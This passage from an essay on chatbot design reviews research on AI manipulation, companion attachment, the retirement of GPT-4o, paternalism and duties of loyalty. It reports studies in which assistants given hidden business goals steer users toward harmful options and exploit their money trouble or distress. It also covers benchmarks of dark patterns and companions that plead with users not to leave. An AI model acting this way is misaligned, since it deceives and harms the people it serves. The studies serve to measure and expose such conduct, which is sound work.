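Companion apps sell a relationship, whereas most people open a general assistant to get something done. De Freitas and colleagues excluded general assistants for that reason. But six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had formed their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot, and the student whose AI partner expressed a fear of abandonment was using ChatGPT. He had treated it as a girlfriend, so his case doesn't show how ChatGPT responds when someone finishes an ordinary task, such as looking up a recipe.

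The more obvious danger with assistants is bad advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers built on GPT-4o. Some participants made financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The first adviser was neutral and tried to help, the second had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

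| Adviser | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Effect size (h) | Switched to a harmful option, emotional | Effect size (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | – | 12.8% | – |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 0.68 | 42.3% | 0.68 |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 0.64 | 41.5% | 0.67 |

The effect size is Cohen's h, which compares each percentage with the neutral adviser's using the formula h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. By convention 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial percentages, but the reported effect sizes fit the ones in the table.)

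The list of tactics made no difference to how many people switched, so a company could apparently mislead customers without a psychologist's help, by giving a goal to an assistant that will pursue it. The list may have made the adviser's motive easier to notice, though. In the financial conversations, 29% of people who talked to the third adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the second. Even so, most people found both manipulative advisers helpful.

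The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers gave the advisers each participant's personality scores. They also excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to sway. The experiment shows what an assistant can do when someone tells it to manipulate people, but not how often companies give that instruction.

A chatbot's manner seems to matter less than its goal. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked about giving to charity with one of eight chatbots. Each chatbot combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive style, and emotional or rational arguments. The overall personality did not affect people's decisions, though it did affect how they felt and what they thought of the chatbot. People found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse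 after talking to them, yet tended to donate more. This is odd because, across the study, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more likely to give. The finding is too uncertain to rely on, but it is a reason not to treat low trust as protection against influence.

### What current assistants do when a business gives them a goal

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of instruction a business might really give. In one of its 540 scenarios, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. When given no goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, the model used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

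The study tested 15 models and collected 619,600 replies. Fourteen models pushed the business's choice, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The nine open models recommended that choice in 14% of replies when given no goal and 54% when given one. When the instructions also offered the assistant points for success and told it to think about the customer's wants and fears, the figure rose to 69%. Google's Gemini models followed a plain goal in 87% to 91% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most about 2%, so a capable model can refuse to follow such a goal.

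In the open models, the rate of exploitation rose by 10.4 percentage points when customers mentioned money trouble and by 6.7 when they mentioned distress, compared with matched messages that said the opposite. It did not change when customers said they had nobody to talk to. Loneliness may be more useful to a company that sells companionship than to one that sells airline vouchers.

The customers were scripts, so the study measures attempts, not harm. This matters because Jiang and colleagues cite another study, with 10,101 participants, in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. They also trained software to spot exploitation in the assistants' replies, and it was right 79% of the time. A regulator could use it to choose which transcripts to read, but it makes too many mistakes to settle a case against a company.

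### Benchmarks for assistants

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark for dark patterns in chatbots, tested 14 models on the same 660 prompts. On average, models tried to build a false sense of friendship in 77% of their replies to the relevant prompts, a category the paper called user retention. Rates ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and companies have since replaced nearly all of these models.

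Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested four models on their *INTIMA* benchmark, using 368 prompts based on psychology and users' own accounts. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they kept a boundary. Another benchmark, HumaneBench, included respect for users' attention among its principles. According to dig.watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, two thirds of the 15 models turned harmful when told to disregard people's well-being, and only four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, resisted the instruction.

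The 2026 results cover newer models but still depend heavily on instructions. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 assistants an objective hidden from a simulated user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 kinds of manipulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. The other nine models scored lower, including GPT-5.4, even though it is one of the most capable. Attempts to create dependency averaged between 2 and 3 out of 10. Emotional blackmail was rare, but where it was stronger, the user was much less able to resist. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, so the two may share blind spots.

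Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, give a reason not to rank models overall from safest to most manipulative. They tested six leading models in six settings, from negotiation to office-style tasks, and compared the rankings from each setting. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. A model that negotiates honestly may therefore still manipulate in another job, so a product team has to test the model in the job it will do.

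Most benchmarks also test models through the API, and the audit by Kirgis and colleagues showed that a model can behave quite differently in the app. Researchers could test whether the 37% figure has any counterpart among assistants by sending the same goodbyes to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in their ordinary apps. Until then, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that many assistants will manipulate people when a business gives them a reason to, and that an assistant can plead as a partner would when people treat it as one.

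### Attached, addicted or neither?

A review led by Onour Impram of Marmara University and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University found that research does not yet justify calling heavy chatbot users addicted, as news reports often do. Dolan (2026) reported the findings in December in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to when distressed, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses painfully when apart. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite harm. Impram and colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots against these definitions. People had formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural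 addiction. One of the studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app.

The review is a useful check on loose language, but it has a serious weakness. The records of the original search were lost, so the team had to verify its sources again, dropping two and adding one. The review does not claim to have found every relevant study, and a lack of proof of addiction in 12 studies does not prove that nobody is addicted.

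However, in an analysis reported by PsyPost, users described chatbots dominating their thoughts, failed attempts to quit and distress when they could not get access, all of which match established criteria for behavioural addiction. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) found emotional attachment in 4,432 posts about Character.AI, a fifth of those it covered. But people who post about a chatbot are likely to care about it more than most users do. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* also notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis.

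Product changes offer a better test, because they separate people from a companion without anyone planning an experiment. Some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality, according to Boles (2026) in *Chatbot attachment issues*. When Replika removed erotic role play, users reacted with grief and anger that *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal. These reactions look like the pain of separation, which is one part of attachment, but they don't show whether the companion had also given anyone the confidence to explore the world.

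Manipulation can work without any of this, since five minutes with Jessie were enough. A person can also be worse off without being addicted. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI relationship took time and energy away from relationships with people. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions relieve loneliness. Both effects could occur in the same person, who could feel better after a conversation but see less of their friends over the year.

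Studies that only observe users are harder to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes research in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The essay attributes the low well-being to confiding, but unhappiness may also have led people to confide more.

### Designed, learned or written by another user

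De Freitas and colleagues could not tell where the manipulative farewells came from. A company might have instructed its chatbots to keep people talking. A model might also have learned to plead during training that rewarded engagement, as simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest it could, or from human writing, in which lovers often beg each other to stay.

On some apps, manipulative behavior may also come from the users who create the characters. Character.ai offers millions of user-created characters, and the audit drew popular characters at random from Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie. A user also created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character who had a mental illness. The woman who dated the companion had not known the book and had thought the character was a gentleman.

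Chen and Hiniker write that AI companions are "designed to" hold on to users, but interviews with users can't show what a company intended. The paywall is the best evidence of a business decision, because somebody set the limit on free messages. That person may not have foreseen that users would use up those messages in arguments.

The company could trace the cause by sending the same goodbyes to its model before and after engagement training, and with and without each character's description. If the cause is an instruction, someone can delete it, and if it is the training, engineers need to change what they reward. For characters written by users, the company would need a rule that overrides the character whenever someone wants to leave. The rule would make some characters, such as a jealous villain, less convincing, but most users would probably accept that.

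## What if users want what harms them, or harms people who are not users?

A rule that lets users leave a companion chatbot that acts jealous is easy to defend, because they have just said they want to go. Other users want to stay with a chatbot that may be bad for them. If it is, their wishes (what they ask for or choose) conflict with their interests (what is good for them over time). A product can also serve its users well while hurting affected non-users, who never chose it. Telling designers to take the user's side doesn't resolve either conflict.

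### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Thousands protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. By that Sunday Sam Altman had promised to bring the model back, though it returned only for paying users. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, he admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model people relied on for their work.

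In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, mostly for work. One user explained why the same app with a new model was no substitute: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users' rights came up in 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15% of other posts, but there was no clear increase in the language of grief. Rights also came up in just over half of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", though Lai treats this result as only suggestive because the group is so small.

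The restored choice had limits. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. If OpenAI was counting all its users, the percentage understates demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o.

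Subscribers had 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers can use its remaining standard versions through the API until 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave them three months' notice of that date, half the minimum it normally promises for generally available models.

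### Were the protesters users to represent or people to protect?

One reading is that the protesters were users like any others and deserved an advocate. They had said what they needed and often why. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family, to sort them. Nearly 23,000 posts contained a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories. The most common reason was trust or an ongoing relationship (37%), followed by the model's style and the quality of its replies (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equal replacement (28%).

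Some of these people may also have had few alternatives. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought socially isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She expected that losing it would feel like losing a friend for some of them.

On the other reading, the attachment itself harmed users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) takes this view, interpreting the protest as grief at a broken attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Three days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. By February 2026 the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming replies had contributed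 to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

Under the second reading, no protest could ever count against removing the model, because anyone who misses it can be called dependent and anyone who doesn't has no complaint. The first reading has the opposite fault. It relies on people's own judgment of what is good for them, and someone whom a chatbot has flattered for a year may sincerely report that it saved them. Posts can't show which reading is right, since neither Lai nor Wu knew how the writers were doing.

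Each reading is probably right about different people. The outside audit found GPT-4o much worse than GPT-5 at handling delusions, which is a good reason to keep GPT-4o away from users at risk, but a weaker reason to take it from the user in Lai's collection who had called it "my partner in my creative business".

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Lai quotes a protester who compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" and claiming to know what the child wanted.

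The comparison fits the model switching in September better than the retirement in February. OpenAI's retirement announcement cited low use and better replacements, and did not mention emotional reliance. A shop that stops selling an unpopular product is making a business decision, although its customers can usually go to another shop, and nobody else could supply GPT-4o. When ChatGPT switched models during an emotional conversation, the system overrode a choice the user had made and was still relying on.

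Altman answered the charge by saying that OpenAI would hold people to their own standards. He worried about users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)", as Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* quoted him. The words in brackets distinguish this from a parent's control over a child, because they let users define their own well-being. But he also said that treating adults like adults would sometimes mean pushing back so that they get "what they really want", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*. That leaves the company to guess what people really want, and it could use such a guess to justify almost anything.

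It would be safer to ask users. ChatGPT could ask new users what it should do if they began spending every evening with it, and remind them of their answer if they did. Some would reply that they wanted no interference, and would still say so a year later after thinking hard about it. The company could then leave them alone or override them, but if it overrode them, it could no longer claim to be following their considered wishes.

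Controls are another way to avoid deciding for everyone. The warmth settings let one person have a cheerful assistant and another a dry one. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reported that Altman used the same principle to defend plans, announced in October 2025, to let verified adults generate erotica. Settings work well for differences of taste, but they do little for someone who can't see that the warmth is the problem and turns it up.

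A third reply is to intervene only when the risk is serious. Few people would object if a chatbot stopped playing along with a user who was planning suicide. By this standard, a chatbot should not intervene merely because a topic is sensitive or emotional. A widow who wants to talk about her husband's funeral is emotional but in no danger, and she may have chosen GPT-4o because of how it talks.

Together, these replies support a gentler handling of GPT-4o than OpenAI's. Platformer argued for several months' notice before any model disappears, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new one. But optional access is risky, because the people who would go to the trouble of keeping GPT-4o are the most attached to it, so they probably include many of those it could hurt. A company that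 kept it available would have to watch for danger in those conversations and tell users when and why it steps in.

### Six ways to make a chatbot harder to use

Users' wishes and interests can also conflict over effort. Most people want a chatbot to save them work, but they may learn less if it does. Chen and Gero (2026) tested this in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* by making a chatbot awkward to use in six ways.

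Each of 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They used each awkward version once, an ordinary chatbot once and no chatbot once, in varying order. After each paragraph, they rated the workload and how strongly they felt the writing was their own. They then did some arithmetic to clear their minds and tried to recall what they had written. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.00 out of 5 for ownership.

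| Version | What the participant had to do | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Work from the chatbot's questions, because it gave no answers | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Build the paragraph from one-sentence replies | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Slide a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 |
| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
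| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to read the reply | 1.00 |
| No chatbot | Write alone | 2.71 |

All six versions raised the workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot. People finished in just over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and took more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. Five of the six improved recall, and Elenchus helped most, raising the average score from 0.38 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

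Whether the effort was worthwhile depended on what people were trying to do. One participant found the questions in Elenchus helpful for working out an argument. Another had already chosen a position and wanted facts to support it, so the questions got in the way. Other designs led people to spend effort on something other than the writing. People using Timer Lockout worried about losing the text before they had finished reading, and one participant got past Think Multiplier's word limit by typing repeated letters.

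Usability engineers have traditionally tried to remove effort, and by that standard the ordinary chatbot was easily the best version. But people who used it hardly remembered their paragraphs and did not feel the writing was theirs. This is a good reason to doubt that easier is always better, though it does little to justify adding obstacles everywhere, since someone complaining about a parking fine doesn't need to remember the letter. Writing alone also led to better memory and a stronger sense of ownership than any version of the chatbot, and it was faster on average than using any of the six awkward versions. For a student who only wanted to write and remember a short paragraph, the best design might be one that suggests closing the chatbot. Chen and Gero did not measure the quality of the paragraphs, so the chatbot may have helped in ways that don't appear in their figures.

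The experiment had only 24 participants and used short tasks, so it can't show what friction does over months of use. But many participants wanted to switch friction on for some tasks and off for others, which suggests that products could add it without being paternalistic by letting users control it. ChatGPT has offered a similar option since July 2025 in Study Mode, which takes people through a problem in steps. However, a student in a hurry can still turn it off when it would help most.

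### People the stance leaves out

The objection to paternalism no longer applies when the person at risk is someone other than the user. If a man asks a chatbot for a fake nude picture of a colleague, delaying or refusing the request protects her, and his considered wishes are irrelevant.

A team that studies only its users may never hear from her. It may also overlook the people users discuss in their prompts, such as the husband whose marriage problems end up on a company's servers. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes others further from the conversation. Workers in Kenya, Uganda and India earned $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for ChatGPT in nine-hour shifts, without support for the psychological effects. Their work made the product more pleasant for users, so a team could have counted it as a success for user focus. For a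 planned data centre in Mesa, Arizona, Google's water price was just over $6 per 1,000 gallons, while residents paid almost $11.

Ghosh and colleagues blame much of this on the industry's decision to make the chatbot the standard form of AI. They argue that a single fluent reply hides other possible answers and sounds authoritative, so people rely on it too much. Employers then expect people to use chatbots, which attracts more investment and data centres. As money and talent move into chatbots, alternatives become harder to find. Conversation also removes the need for technical skill. On X, for example, users could get the chatbot Grok to undress the person in a photo just by asking it under the post.

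Their argument is strongest on this last point, because it shows that the same quality can be good for users and bad for others. A user-focused designer would recommend letting people ask for what they want in plain words, and this also helps someone who wants to make a humiliating picture of a colleague. But people could still make such pictures without a chat box. Ghosh and colleagues mention websites where people only have to upload a photo. They also accept that data centres raised electricity prices before chatbots, though they think chatbots have made the problem much worse.

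They would like to see more tools built for particular tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes a smaller change, keeping the conversation but having several personas reply instead of one. This might show users more than one point of view, though its effects still need testing, and it would not help the residents of Mesa.

### Who decides which people count?

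Designers who follow their own sense of what matters may not represent the public's priorities. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners, and asked each to pick the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. When asked about specific systems, such as one that screens loan applications, practitioners also rated most values as less important than the public did.

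The survey predates ChatGPT, and the researchers recruited most of the practitioners through Twitter, so the exact figures may not hold today. Politics explained about a quarter of the gap on fairness, since liberals made up 52% of the practitioners and 26% of the public sample. People who knew about UX research rated most values higher than others did. That is mildly encouraging for user advocates, but it doesn't show that these people ranked the values as the public would.

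Deferring to the public would not solve the problem either. People want safety, performance and privacy for themselves, while fairness and solidarity often concern other people. A team that copied the public's ranking might therefore give small groups and non-users less attention than practitioners would have given them unprompted. Jakesch and colleagues warn that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but can't replace ethical reasoning.

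Companies decide whose interests count largely by who pays and who complains. Paying subscribers got GPT-4o back within days, and business customers later kept it for seven weeks longer than subscribers did. The people who labelled text for ChatGPT lacked this leverage because they weren't doing that work as customers. For each new feature, a team could identify the non-users it is most likely to affect and interview some of them before launch. The team should also have someone other than the user advocate argue for non-users, because one person can't credibly represent both groups.

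### A legal duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of loyalty and care, and must not profit at their expense. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that a company should owe the same duty when it designs a chatbot to behave like a human adviser. The assistant would have to act in the user's best interests, disclose conflicts of interest and protect what the user tells it. It could still try to be engaging, as long as the user's interests came first.

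Suppose Owen and Claire have separated, and a court will decide where their daughter lives. Owen pastes two years of Claire's private messages into his AI assistant, including some about her depression, and asks for the harshest possible letter to the judge. He wants a furious letter, but it would probably damage his case. A calm statement that accurately quotes her worst messages would serve his interests better. Claire has an interest in keeping her illness out of it.

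A fiduciary assistant would warn Owen that the letter could backfire and offer to draft the calm version. If it recommended a law firm that paid the company, it would have to tell him about the payment. The company could not sell or share his conversation without his explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. These duties would all benefit Owen, and they would resolve the conflict between what he wants and what is good for him about as well as a sensible friend could.

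The duty of loyalty protects Claire much less than Owen. Her messages are safe from sale only because Owen shared them, and the duty gives her no right to have them deleted. Erickson would let an assistant refuse illegal or highly unethical requests, and thinks it matters whether a harm falls on other people. This should stop the assistant from inventing an incident, but it is much less clear that it would prevent quoting a real message about depression. A more loyal assistant might choose the quotation that hurt her most. Owen's lawyer might do the same, but a lawyer also has duties to the court, and Claire can hire her own. To protect people like her, a duty of loyalty for AI would need similar limits from a source other than loyalty.

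Erickson answers three likely objections. One is that a chatbot is only a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson replies that a chatbot, unlike a hammer, gives advice on matters such as divorce, and that the duty would fall on the company that built it. Another objection is that an assistant bound to protect people's interests would nag them or refuse their requests, which raises the charge of paternalism again. Erickson's example is someone who asks for the best vape. The assistant could mention the risks and still answer, as a good adviser would, but where to draw the line in harder cases remains open.

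The feasibility objection is the most serious. Erickson replies that medicine and law are also demanding businesses, and that doctors and lawyers meet their duties. They do, but a doctor can examine the patient, whereas the assistant has only Owen's account of his marriage. Claire may also be a user, asking the same assistant how to answer whatever Owen sends to the judge. A law firm checks for conflicts like this and would normally turn one of them away, but a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users may not know it is advising both.
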